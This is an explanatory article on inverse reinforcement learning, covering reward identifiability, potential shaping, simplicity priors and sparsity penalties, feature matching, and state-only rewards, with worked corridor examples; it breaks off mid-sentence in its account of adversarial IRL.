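# Simple reward functions in inverse reinforcement learning, and how well they transfer to new environments

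## Inferring a reward from behaviour, and why a preference for simple rewards is needed

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each state of the world, or to each state and action. IRL methods assume that the demonstrator (the person, animal or program under observation) acts to make the total of those numbers large over time. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a designer writes the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL appeals to engineers because many tasks are easier to demonstrate than to describe with a reward function. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives walking and driving as examples.

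Economists have worked on the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and find that they use nearly the same mathematics for different aims. Economists mostly want to forecast how people would respond to a tax or price they have never faced, while machine-learning researchers mostly want to train a machine from expert examples. Both aims require the inferred reward to remain accurate in circumstances where nobody has observed the demonstrator.

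### A corridor with a charger

Suppose a robot is in a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with a battery charger in cell 5. At each step the robot chooses "left" or "right" and moves one cell in that direction, or stays where it is if a wall blocks it. It earns a reward of 1 for every step it spends in cell 5 and nothing elsewhere.

This is a small Markov decision process, the standard model of decisions that unfold over time. It has a set of states (the five cells), a set of actions, a reward function r and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward t steps away counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one. The process also has dynamics, which are the probabilities that each action in each state leads to each next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action.

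A policy gives the action, or the probabilities of actions, in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards from that state on. With γ = 0.9, the policy "always right" has value 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 in cell 5, then 9 in cell 4, 8.1 in cell 3, 7.29 in cell 2 and 6.561 in cell 1. No other policy does better. Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. In cell 3, Q is 8.1 for "right" and 0.9 × 7.29 = 6.561 for "left".

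Suppose an observer who doesn't know the reward sees the robot start in cell 3, drive to cell 5 and stay there. Behaviour cloning (BC) can learn a policy directly from this record by supervised prediction of the demonstrator's action in each state. It would learn "right" for cells 3, 4 and 5 without inferring the reward behind those actions. IRL instead looks for a reward under which this behaviour makes sense, then computes a policy from that reward.

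### Too many rewards fit

The robot's behaviour is always consistent with more than one reward. If every cell earns zero, all policies tie, so always moving right and driving in circles are both optimal. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterized the full set of rewards that make a given policy optimal, and treated the size of that set as a key issue for every algorithm they proposed. That set always includes the zero reward, so claiming only that the robot maximizes some reward rules out no behaviour, in this corridor or any other.

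Throwing out the zero reward does not help much. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward for moving from s to s' by

r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

This change is called potential shaping. Along any path, the γΦ(s') added on one step offsets the Φ(s) subtracted on the next, leaving only −Φ of the starting state. This remainder is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They also proved that any other change, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive constant, may alter the best policy unless one assumes more about the environment.

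Shaping is harmless if the learner stores the shaped reward as a function of the cell the robot left and the cell it entered, because the shaped and original rewards then have the same best policy under any dynamics. But many methods store a reward for each state and action, which means averaging over the next state using the dynamics of the demonstration. If Φ equals the values computed above, then in cell 3 "right" earns 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 8.1 = 0, and "left" earns 0.9 × 7.29 − 8.1 = −1.539. The same arithmetic in the other cells gives a table that fits the demonstration perfectly, in which "right" always earns zero and "left" always earns a negative reward.

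Suppose a technician then swaps the motor wires, so that "right" moves the robot left. Under the original reward, 1 in cell 5, a planner that knows about the swap chooses "left" and the robot reaches the charger. If the planner uses the table as its reward instead, it keeps choosing "right" and the robot ends up against the wall in cell 1. Starting from cell 3, the robot then earns nothing under the true reward, when it could have earned 8.1. Rawat and Rust make the general point that rewards that differ by shaping imply identical behaviour under the old dynamics but can imply different behaviour under new ones.

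### Demonstrators who make mistakes

So far the robot has been flawless. Real demonstrators are not, and under strict optimality a single slip can rule out the true reward. Much of the current work assumes a soft-optimal demonstrator instead, one who picks actions with probabilities

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s,a)/σ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/σ),

where the sum runs over all available actions b and σ > 0 sets the amount of noise. Q now takes account of the demonstrator's own future noise: Q(s,a) equals r(s,a) plus γ times the expected value of the next state, and the value of a state is σ log Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/σ), a smoothed version of the maximum. With two actions and σ = 1, the demonstrator takes the worse action about 12% of the time when the two differ by 2 in long-run value, and about 0.7% of the time when they differ by 5. Mistakes happen, but costly ones are rare. As σ shrinks to zero the demonstrator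 becomes strictly optimal.

There are two stories behind the formula. Economists suppose that people maximize exactly, but that passing considerations invisible to the observer nudge each choice. Machine-learning researchers suppose that the agent earns a bonus for randomizing, which, as Gleave and Toyer put it, lets an algorithm treat suboptimal actions as random mistakes. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that, with matching noise levels, the two give the same policy, so no record of states and actions could tell them apart. (A demonstrator with systematic biases fits neither story.)

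Soft optimality rules out some rewards. The zero reward now predicts that the robot is equally likely to go left or right in every cell, so a robot that reliably drives right rules it out. Shaping still can't be detected, because it shifts Q by the same amount for every action in a state, and a common shift cancels in the formula. Kang also states the converse, crediting earlier work in econometrics and machine learning: for fixed dynamics and discount factor, two rewards produce the same soft-optimal policy only if they differ by shaping. In the corridor, a reward for each state and action has ten numbers, but the policy has only five, one probability of going right per cell. The missing five are the values of Φ, and more demonstrations from the same corridor cannot determine them.

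Rawat and Rust point out that, when σ = 1, one member of this family always fits, namely the reward log π(a | s), the logarithm of the demonstrator's own choice probabilities. If every state has value zero, then Q(s,a) is log π(a | s), the exponentials of Q(s,a) sum to one over the actions, and the value of each state is log 1 = 0, as assumed. This holds whatever the dynamics are, so a learner who settles on this reward will reproduce the demonstrator's old policy in every environment with the same states and actions, even if the actions have different effects. IRL with no restriction on the reward therefore contains BC as a special case, and the data cannot rule it out.

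Econometricians often remove this ambiguity by assuming that the reward of one action in each state is known in advance. Kang calls this a normalization and not a restriction, since the model can still represent any preferences over states and actions. Rawat and Rust call it far from innocuous, since a wrong choice still fits perfectly and may give wrong forecasts. The two descriptions concern different uses of the model: any choice fits the observed behaviour equally well, but the choice matters when predicting behaviour under new dynamics. The misleading reward table in the corridor example follows this convention, with "right" worth zero in every cell.

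Some rewards can't be inferred for a simpler reason, which is that the demonstrator can't reach them. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for a fixed starting distribution and fixed dynamics, behaviour determines the reward only up to shaping and changes in places the demonstrator has no chance of visiting. If a locked door leads off cell 4, the demonstrations are consistent with any reward in the room behind it, and a wrong guess about that reward matters only once somebody opens the door.

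### The conjecture, and a test of it

A learner must add assumptions that do not come from the data. It can limit the reward class, which is the set of reward functions it may choose from. It can also apply a simplicity prior, which is any restriction, penalty or probability distribution that favours simpler rewards. For example, a simplicity prior might penalise rewards that are non-zero in many states, or rule out rewards that depend on the action.

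The hope that a learned reward will transfer goes back to the start of the field. Stuart Russell posed the IRL problem in 1998, and *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) credits him with the argument that a reward transfers better than a policy, because slightly noisier dynamics can make a learned policy unusable while leaving the reward as good as before. Two years later, Ng and Russell made the stronger claim that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) list the idea as a presupposition, which seems accurate.

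The conjecture is false as a statement about all rewards. The reward log π(a | s) is exactly as long as the policy and transfers exactly as well. The policy is also not always longer than the reward, since the policy "always move right" is as short as the reward "1 in cell 5". In a building with a hundred rooms, the policy is longer because it needs a direction for every room, while a reward for reaching a single charger still takes one line to describe. The conjecture is best read as a claim about the rewards that demonstrators really have, or that a sensible learner would pick.

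We can test this interpretation by recording a demonstrator in one environment and fitting both a reward and a behavioural cloning (BC) policy to the recording. We then compute a policy from the reward under the dynamics of a different environment and compare its performance there with that of the BC policy. Using an inferred reward or a copied policy in a changed environment is called transfer.

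An inferred reward can be judged by how well it guides a machine or how well it predicts behaviour. If the aim is to guide a machine, the natural measure is suboptimality, which is the value lost, under the true reward, when the machine uses the learned policy instead of the best one. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) take the worst case of this loss over a set of dynamics. Arora and Doshi explain why simpler measures, which compare rewards or policies directly, mislead. Two rewards can differ in every number and still imply the same policy, and two policies can differ only in the one state that decides the task. Calculating suboptimality requires the true reward, which nobody has for a human being, so with real people a researcher can only check whether the method predicts their actions.

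The comparison also favours the reward-based policy, because it can plan with a model of the new environment or practise in it, and the cloned policy can't. A stronger baseline would be a copying method trained across many environments, with a description of each as an input. Rawat and Rust note that economists' purely descriptive models can forecast in this way when past government policies have varied enough. Their counterexample is Denmark, which has taxed new cars heavily for so long, and with so little variation, that the historical record gives such a model almost nothing to learn from.

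### How copying fails, and what can change

BC can go wrong even if the environment stays the same. The robot's record covers only cells 3, 4 and 5. If the copy errs once in cell 3 and rolls back to cell 2, it has no examples to follow, and its next action may be no better than a guess. Martin's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list this drift among the standard weaknesses of cloning. A copy that errs on 1% of steps has a 63% chance of at least one error in 100 steps. If the copy never recovers from an error, every later step is also bad, so the expected number of bad steps grows roughly with the square of the task's length. A policy computed from a reward can choose a good action in cell 2, provided that the learner has assigned sensible rewards there.

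In experiments, a reward that beats BC in the original environment may do so only because the policy trained on it recovers from drift. Changed dynamics are a separate problem. After the wire swap, the cloned policy still chooses actions with high confidence in every familiar cell, but those actions are wrong.

Tests of transfer can vary several things, and they make different demands on a reward:

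- **New starting states.** The robot starts in cell 1. The reward must be right in places the demonstrator rarely or never visited.
- **A new layout.** Builders add a side passage. The reward must extend to states that did not exist, which usually means building it from features, measured properties such as distance to a wall.
- **New dynamics.** The floor becomes slippery, or someone swaps the wires. Villin and colleagues mention the mass and friction of objects that a robot handles, and road conditions in a driving simulator. Here shaping terms that carry the old dynamics do their damage.
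- **A new body.** A robot with legs replaces the one with wheels. A reward attached to "left" and "right" may have no meaning for it, while a reward attached to being at the charger still does.

### A simple guess and a simple truth

Whether a simplicity prior helps in any of these cases depends on whether the demonstrator's true reward is simple. Suppose cell 2 has a wet floor, and the robot's true reward includes a penalty of 1 for each step there. The robot starts in cell 1 and has to cross cell 2 to reach the charger, so it drives right, exactly as it would without the penalty. A learner that prefers rewards with few non-zero entries will infer "1 in cell 5", and no strictly optimal demonstration in this corridor will contradict it.

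Then builders open a dry detour from cell 1 to cell 3 that takes one step longer. The detour is worth 5.90 under the true reward and the wet route 5.66, so the robot takes the detour. The wet route is worth 6.56 under the simple reward, so the learner predicts that the robot will drive straight through the water. The same learner with the same prior would have been right if the true reward had no penalty for water.

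Preferring simple rewards is therefore different from assuming that the demonstrator's true reward is simple, and studies differ in which they do. Villin and colleagues assume that the expert's true reward is a weighted sum of known features, and their guarantees depend on this assumption. Ng and Russell's heuristics concern only how the learner should choose among rewards that already fit the behaviour. In a simulation, the researcher writes the true reward and can make it as simple as the method requires, which isn't possible when the demonstrator is a real person, such as a taxi driver.

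## Linear rewards and sparsity penalties

Ng and Russell's way of choosing among the many rewards that fit was a linear program, a type of optimization problem that standard software solves exactly. Its unknowns are the rewards R(s), one number for each state. The learner knows the dynamics and the demonstrator's whole policy π. Write W(s,a) for the expected value of the next state if the demonstrator takes action a in state s and follows π from then on. The program is to maximize

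Σ_s min_{a≠π(s)} [W(s,π(s)) − W(s,a)] − λ Σ_s |R(s)|

subject to W(s,π(s)) ≥ W(s,a) for every state and action, and |R(s)| ≤ Rmax for every state.

The constraints on W keep only the rewards that make the demonstrated policy optimal. As Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) explain in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, these constraints are linear in R because W averages the values under the demonstrated policy, V = (I − γP)⁻¹R, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities under that policy. Any reward that is the same in every state, including zero, satisfies the constraints. The program uses the sum of minima, known as the margin, to avoid such rewards, since the margin is large only when a single wrong step greatly lowers the value. Doubling every reward doubles the margin, so the program also needs the cap Rmax.

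The last term is the simplicity prior, a penalty of λ times the L1 norm ‖R‖₁, which is the sum of the rewards' absolute values. The penalty per unit of reward is the same however small the reward is, so a reward that adds less than λ per unit to the margin drops to zero. A penalty on squared rewards would shrink them all without making any of them exactly zero.

### The program in the corridor

In the five-cell corridor, with γ = 0.9, Rmax = 1 and the policy "always right", the margin works out as

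6.878 R(5) − 2 R(1) − 1.8 R(2) − 1.62 R(3) − 1.458 R(4).

Each cell's reward stays at its cap until λ passes the size of its coefficient, then falls to zero:

| λ | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1.458 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 1.458 to 1.62 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.62 to 1.8 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.8 to 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 to 6.878 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
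| above 6.878 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The learner recovers the robot's true reward for any λ between 2 and 6.878. Ng and Russell saw a similar trend in a 5×5 grid with one rewarded square. According to The Gradient's summary of their figure, the estimated reward became simpler as λ rose.

The penalty matters less here than it might seem from the table. The dense reward in the top row is twice the true reward minus 1 in every cell. Doubling a reward and subtracting the same constant everywhere doesn't change which policy is best. The dense and sparse rewards lead to the same actions in this corridor, with or without the wire swap.

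The sparse and dense rewards produce different behavior when builders add cells. Suppose a new four-cell passage runs from cell 1 to cell 5, one step longer than the corridor, and the learner gives the new cells a reward of zero because it has no data about them. Under the sparse reward, the corridor is worth 6.56 from cell 1 and the passage 5.90, so the robot stays in the corridor. Under the dense reward, they are worth 3.12 and 4.90, so the robot needlessly takes the longer route. Zero is a sensible default for unfamiliar states only if most familiar states also have a reward of zero, which is a practical argument for sparsity.

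However, some of the rows are misleading. With λ = 1.9, the learner infers that the robot dislikes cell 1 and is indifferent to cells 2 to 4. Cell 1 keeps its penalty longest because of the corridor's layout and the discount factor, not the robot's preferences. No λ produces the reward of the robot that dislikes the wet floor, which is −1 in cell 2, 1 in cell 5 and zero elsewhere.

### Choosing λ, and a version with a guarantee

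Zhu and colleagues prove that any such problem has a critical λ above which the zero reward is optimal, and they suggest searching for a value just below it to get the "simplest" reward. In the corridor, the critical value is 6.878 and the advice works. It suits a demonstrator with one dominant goal, but if the demonstrator also has a second, weaker preference, the recovered reward may omit it well before λ reaches the critical value.

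They also tested the program on a 16×16 grid where 10% of moves were random. With λ = 2, the cosine similarity between the recovered and true rewards was 0.85 (1 would mean identical up to scale), and the two rewards implied the same action in 94% of squares. Solving the program took 1.65 seconds. The test used the same dynamics as the demonstration, so it measures recovery and not transfer.

The hard constraints cause trouble when behaviour is inconsistent. If an animal chases one piece of food and then another, there may be no single non-zero reward on location that makes all its moves optimal, and the program then returns a reward of zero. To avoid this, Zhu and colleagues split the record into stretches and fit a reward to each, which requires knowing or estimating when the goal changed.

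The learner must often estimate the dynamics too, and a reward that fits the estimate may not fit the real environment. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, address this with a different program, which finds the reward with the smallest L1 norm under which the demonstrated action beats every alternative by at least 1 in every state. They assume that some reward makes every demonstrated action strictly better than the others. Let β be the margin that such a reward can achieve in every state when its L1 norm is 1. They prove that, for n states and k actions, on the order of (n²/β²) log(nk) samples are enough for the learned reward to make the demonstrated policy optimal under the true dynamics, with high probability.

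The sparsity penalty helps limit the effect of errors in the estimated dynamics in this proof. Such an error can distort a comparison between two actions by at most its size times ‖R‖₁, so a reward with a small norm is less sensitive to it. But the guarantee applies only to the demonstrated policy in the original environment. In the corridor, even with perfectly known dynamics, the program returns a reward of 1 in cell 5 and −0.271 in cell 1. Under the charger reward alone, going the wrong way in cell 1 is worse than going the right way by only 0.729, and a small penalty there is the change that adds least to ‖R‖₁ while raising the difference to 1. The demonstrated policy is optimal under this reward, as the theorem guarantees, but the robot's true reward has no penalty in cell 1.

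### Linear rewards and feature matching

When states are new, or too many to list, the learner can replace the table with a weighted sum of features:

r(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s).

In a linear reward, the designer chooses the features φ and the learner finds the weights w. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* already uses such a reward for infinite state spaces. It bounds each weight between −1 and 1 and has no λ term, so the reward's simplicity comes entirely from the short list of features.

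Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that with linear rewards a learner can do nearly as well as the demonstrator without finding the right weights. Weights do not change over time, so they can come outside the sum of discounted rewards:

E[Σ_t γ^t w·φ(s_t)] = w · E[Σ_t γ^t φ(s_t)] = w·μ(π).

The vector μ(π) holds the expected discounted total of each feature under policy π. Two policies with the same totals have the same value under every linear reward in those features. If the totals are merely close, so that the distance between the learner's μ(π) and the demonstrator's μ_E is at most ε, then

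|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ ε

for all weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. The first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The second holds because the length of w, ‖w‖₂, is never more than the sum of its absolute values.

Suppose a driver cares about two features, being in the right lane and being too close to the car ahead. With γ = 0.9, a feature that is present at every step has a discounted total of 10. The driver's totals are 8 for the right lane and 1 for being too close. A learned policy has totals of 7.7 and 1.2, which are √(0.3² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.36 away from the driver's. If the driver's true weights are 0.6 and −0.4, the driver's value is 4.4 and the learned policy's is 4.14, a loss of 0.26. For any other true weights within the bound, the loss is at most 0.36.

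To find such a policy, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm repeats two steps. It finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, then computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the collection. It stops when the margin falls to ε, at which point some mixture of the collected policies has feature totals within ε of the demonstrator's. Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of rounds needed grows only slightly faster than the number of features.

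The guarantee covers every weight vector, so the learner never has to identify the true one, which helps on the old road but is a weakness on a new one. Suppose the old road allowed three ways of driving. Always keeping right gives totals of 10 for being in the right lane and 5 for being too close to other cars, keeping right except to overtake gives 8 and 1, and always keeping left gives 0 and 0.5. The driver chooses the second. If the weights are a for the right lane and −(1 − a) for being too close, this choice is optimal for any a between about 0.06 and 0.67.

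Now roadworks leave the driver only two options. Keeping right gives totals of 9 and 5, and keeping left gives totals of 2 and 0.5. Keeping right is better if a is above 0.39, and keeping left is better if a is below it. The demonstrations fit values of a on both sides of 0.39. The learner can't match the driver's totals on the new road either, because nobody has observed them. To transfer, the learner needs at least roughly correct weights, which feature matching doesn't ensure.

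Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm need not recover the true reward, and their driving simulator illustrates this. One of the authors drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm reproduced all five using 15 features. For a "nasty" driver who tried to hit other cars, it sensibly gave collisions a positive weight of 0.234. This driver never left the road on either side, yet the learned weights were −0.110 for leaving it on the left and −0.006 for leaving it on the right. The driver's recorded totals for those two features don't explain this nearly twentyfold difference, but it would still lead a planner that had to leave the road to prefer the right side.

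### Penalties as priors

The L1 penalty also has a probabilistic interpretation. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a prior probability distribution over rewards and update it on the demonstrations D by Bayes' rule:

P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) P(R).

Their likelihood P(D | R) is proportional to exp(α Σ Q*(s,a;R)), where the sum runs over the observed state-action pairs, Q* is the value of each action under the best policy for R, and α represents the learner's confidence that the demonstrator acts well. The prior P(R) can favor simple rewards.

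A Laplace prior gives the reward in each state a density proportional to exp(−|R(s)|/b), where b sets the typical size of the rewards. Its negative logarithm, summed over states, is ‖R‖₁/b plus a constant. The most probable reward function given the demonstrations therefore maximizes the log-likelihood minus λ‖R‖₁, with λ = 1/b. Ng and Russell's program subtracts the same penalty from a margin instead of a log-likelihood, so it is only analogous to this Bayesian estimate.

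A negative log prior is also a code length. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for an item of probability p, so choosing the most probable reward is the same as choosing the shortest combined description of the reward and of the behaviour given that reward. The corridor has two candidate rewards, the charger alone (L1 norm 1) and the charger with a wet-floor penalty (L1 norm 2). Under a Laplace prior with b = 0.5, the odds are e² ≈ 7.4 to 1 in favour of the charger alone, a difference of 2.9 bits. If the learner judges that both rewards explain the demonstrations equally well, more demonstrations will not change those odds.

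Other priors give other meanings to "simple":

- **Few non-zero weights.** In one experiment, Abbeel and Ng divided a 128×128 grid into 64 regions. They drew the true reward by giving each region a weight of zero with probability 0.9 and a random positive weight otherwise. As a prior, this charges about 3.2 bits for each non-zero weight, whatever its size.
- **Small weights.** A Gaussian prior gives a penalty on squared weights. It favours many small weights over one large one.
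- **Smoothness.** *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* uses a prior under which states with similar features tend to have similar rewards. If u lists the rewards at a set of reference points and K is the matrix of similarities between them, the log prior is −½uᵀK⁻¹u − ½log|K| plus a constant. The method adds this to the log-likelihood of the demonstrations and fits both together. The resulting reward can curve, but abrupt changes between similar states are expensive.

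Sparsity also depends on which summary of the posterior the learner returns. Under a Laplace prior, the most probable reward can have many exact zeros. Ramachandran and Amir recommend the posterior mean, which averages over all plausible rewards and will rarely be exactly zero anywhere. The resulting reward table can therefore be dense even when the prior favours small rewards.

### Maximum entropy is a different preference

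Maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, sounds like another simplicity prior. Gleave and Toyer call its later form, maximum causal entropy IRL, the most popular formulation of the problem. Many different patterns of behaviour can have the same feature totals as the demonstrator. The method picks the most random of them, the one with the highest entropy, so as not to assume any preference that the totals don't require. If two routes have identical features, it gives them equal probability. In a deterministic environment this leads to

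P(path) ∝ exp(w·φ(path)),

where φ(path) adds up the features along the path. The learner then chooses the weights that make the demonstrated paths most probable.

The entropy term applies to the learner's policy. The method doesn't penalize large or numerous reward weights, and if every state-action pair has its own feature, it will fit a separate reward for each pair. *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* generalizes the entropy term to other convex functions, which also apply to the policy. They are meant to stop constant rewards from explaining the demonstrator's behaviour, so "regularized" in the title doesn't mean that the reward is simple.

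A researcher can encourage sparse weights in a linear reward by subtracting λ‖w‖₁ from the log-likelihood. Without the penalty, the best weights make the learner's feature totals equal the demonstrator's. With it, a weight stays at zero as long as the learner's total for that feature is within λ of the demonstrator's, and each non-zero weight leaves a gap of exactly λ. When there are few demonstrations, many small mismatches are noise, and the penalty helps keep the learned reward from treating them as preferences. The penalty also hides real preferences that happened to make little difference in the demonstrated environment.

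### Choosing features automatically

Everything so far takes the features as given. In *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024) try to choose them from data. Their candidates are the state variables, their squares and their pairwise products, so a state of four numbers gives 14 candidates. Matching the totals of all the candidates amounts to matching the means, variances and covariances of the states that the demonstrator visits.

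The learner then ranks the candidate features. It estimates how densely the demonstrations cover each part of the state space, and multiplies these densities along each trajectory to get the trajectory's probability. It scores each candidate by how strongly its total over a trajectory varies with the log of that probability, using an F-statistic, a standard test of association. The highest-scoring candidates become the features, and maximum-entropy IRL finds their weights.

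Baimukashev and colleagues tested this on three simulated control tasks: swinging up a pendulum, balancing a pole on a cart, and swinging a two-link arm above a set height. They trained a policy on each learned reward and scored the policy by the true reward it earned.

| Features | Pendulum | Cart and pole | Two-link arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables only | −467.8 | 8.4 | −500 |
| Picked by hand | −214.1 | 92.9 | −500 |
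| All candidates | −220.8 | 114.7 | −132.3 |
| Selected automatically | −216.8 | 454.9 | −134.6 |
| Benchmark trained on the true reward | −157.0 | 500 | −73.5 |

Feature selection made a large difference on the cart and pole task, where using every candidate feature failed badly. The researchers suggest that noise or chance correlations between features and rewards misled the learner. On the other two tasks, the selected features did about as well as the full set. The hand-picked features failed on two of the three tasks even though the researchers had refined them by trial and error, so it is risky to rely on a designer's intuition instead of feature selection.

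The scores come from ten starting conditions in each task, with the original dynamics. The ranking may also pick features that don't suit new dynamics, because it treats states the demonstrator visits often as states the demonstrator values. In the corridor, a robot starting in cell 3 always passes through cell 4 on its way to the charger, so a feature for cell 4 could score well because of the layout alone. A reward built on that feature would be wrong once a side passage bypassed the cell.

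Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025), in *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, put the sparsity penalty somewhere else. Their learner improves its weights in steps, and each step minimizes a loss that includes

λ‖Δw‖₁ + (β/2)‖Δw‖₂²,

where Δw is the change in the weights and β here sets the strength of the squared part. Statisticians call this combination an elastic net. It makes the learner adjust only the most important features at each step, but it isn't a preference for a sparse result. All weights start at 0.01, a weight that never changes stays at 0.01, and many sparse steps can add up to a dense reward.

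Their test includes a mild form of transfer. After learning from one demonstration, a simulated point mass could reach a goal and avoid obstacles from new starting positions. One earlier method run for comparison did not learn to avoid the obstacles. Another weighted obstacles so heavily in one layout that the point mass got stuck when it started behind them and never reached the goal. The demonstrator's true cost was a weighted sum of features such as distance to the goal and closeness to obstacles, so a suitable description of the task was available from the start. Even then, whether the learned reward worked from new positions depended on how the weights were found.

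### Simple in which features?

The main objection to all these methods is that how simple a reward is depends on the features used to express it. In the example of the robot and the wet floor, let c be 1 at the charger and m be 1 on the wet floor. Then "charger only" is c, with an L1 norm of 1, and "charger, but avoid water" is c − m, with a norm of 2. A learner with an L1 penalty chooses the first and predicts that the robot will ignore the dry detour.

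Suppose instead that the designer's sensors report m and v = c − m, a measure of battery gained minus water damage. These two features can express the same rewards as before, but "charger, but avoid water" is now simply v, with a norm of 1, while "charger only" is v + m, with a norm of 2. With the same penalty and demonstrations, the learner now predicts that the robot will take the detour. The designer's choice of features, made before seeing any data, determined this prediction.

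The penalty also depends on each feature's units. If a distance feature changes from metres to centimetres, its values grow a hundredfold, so its weight and the penalty on it shrink by the same factor. Abbeel and Ng scale every feature to lie between 0 and 1, which removes the units but requires a range for each feature. A range chosen for the demonstration may be too small for the distances in a larger building.

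Adding more features does not solve the problem. Abbeel and Ng observe that the linear assumption is fairly unrestrictive if the feature set is rich enough, and that a feature for every state and action allows any reward. That includes log π(a | s), which merely reproduces the old policy. With too few features, the true reward may not be a linear combination of them. Abbeel and Ng show that performance then degrades gradually, in proportion to the largest error in the reward at any state. But these errors accumulate over time. If the best linear reward is off by up to 0.05 per step and γ = 0.9, the estimated values of two policies can each be off by 0.5, so the learner could prefer a policy that is worse by 1.

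A program can express a reward more flexibly than a weighted sum, and systems such as GRACE use a language model to write the reward as a short program. The corresponding simplicity prior gives a program of L bits a probability proportional to 2^(−L). The same objection applies to this prior, because a program's length depends on the programming language. The robot's reward takes one line if the language has a built-in function that detects the charger, but a program that has only camera pixels to work with must also include code to recognize a charger. Switching between general-purpose languages changes a program's length by at most a constant, the length of a translator between them. This bound is of little use for rewards of one or two lines, since the translator may be longer than the reward. Using a language model also adds assumptions. For example, the model may include a penalty for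 water because people usually keep electronics dry, even if the demonstrations contain no evidence for such a penalty.

Designed features are still legitimate, and good prior knowledge helps. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm needed fewer demonstrations in their 64-region grid when they specified in advance which regions had non-zero rewards. But if a reward built on features an expert designed transfers well, the expert deserves part of the credit. A fair comparison with copying would give the copied policy the same features.

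Automated selection reduces the designer's role but does not eliminate it. It can identify which candidate features help explain behaviour in the demonstrated environment and drop those that add only noise, but it cannot select a feature that nobody listed or separate two features that always occurred together. If every wet floor in the demonstrations was also dark, a penalty for darkness fits as well as a penalty for water. To tell them apart, the learner needs demonstrations of the robot near a dry, dark floor or a wet, bright one.

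## State-only rewards and separating the goal from the dynamics

Demonstrations can't show whether an agent values an action or its consequence when the two always occur together. If "right" always leads toward the charger, a robot that keeps choosing it may value the charger or may value choosing "right" itself. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, call this separation of immediate from future rewards the fundamental challenge of IRL. One remedy is to allow only state-only rewards, which depend on the agent's state and not on its action.

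### How a reward absorbs the dynamics

A simple example has three states in a row, A, B and G. G is absorbing (the agent never leaves it) and gives a reward of 1 per step. "Right" moves the agent toward G and "left" moves it away, except that "left" at A keeps it at A. With γ = 0.9, the values of A, B and G are 8.1, 9 and 10.

The advantage of an action is Q(s,a) − V(s), its value minus the value of acting optimally. "Right" has an advantage of zero everywhere. "Left" has an advantage of 0.9 × 8.1 − 8.1 = −0.81 at A and 0.9 × 8.1 − 9 = −1.71 at B. At G, "left" does the same thing as "right", so its advantage is also zero.

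The misleading reward table in the corridor was an advantage function, and so is log π(a | s) for a soft-optimal demonstrator with σ = 1. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) call the advantage a heavily "entangled" reward, since it scores each action by what the best policy would do under the old dynamics.

Now swap the effects of the two actions and let each learner start at A:

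| What the learner kept | Action chosen after the swap | True value earned from A |
|---|---|---|
| Copied policy (BC) | right | 0 |
| Advantage reward, replanned | right | 0 |
| State-only reward (1 at G), replanned | left | 8.1 |

If the planner uses the advantage reward, choosing "left" twice would reduce its return by 0.81 + 0.9 × 1.71 = 2.35, and it would receive no advantage reward at G to offset this.

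### Adversarial IRL

Fu and colleagues' method, adversarial IRL (AIRL), is designed to learn the reward and the value function separately. It trains a policy, which acts in the environment, against a discriminator, which estimates the probability D that a given transition came from the demonstrator rather than the policy.

If both sources supply equally many samples, the best possible classifier satisfies

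log D − log(1 − D) = log p_E − log p_π,

where p_E and p_π are the probabilities of the sample under the demonstrator and the policy. AIRL starts from a model in which the demonstrator's trajectories have probability proportional to

p(s₀) Π_t P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) exp(f(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})),

with f a learned score. The policy's trajectories have the same form, with π(a_t | s_t) in place of the exponential. In the ratio of the two, the starting probabilities and the dynamics cancel, which is why AIRL needs no model of the environment. What remains is a sum of f − log π(a | s) over the steps, plus a constant. AIRL uses one term of this sum to classify one transition, which gives

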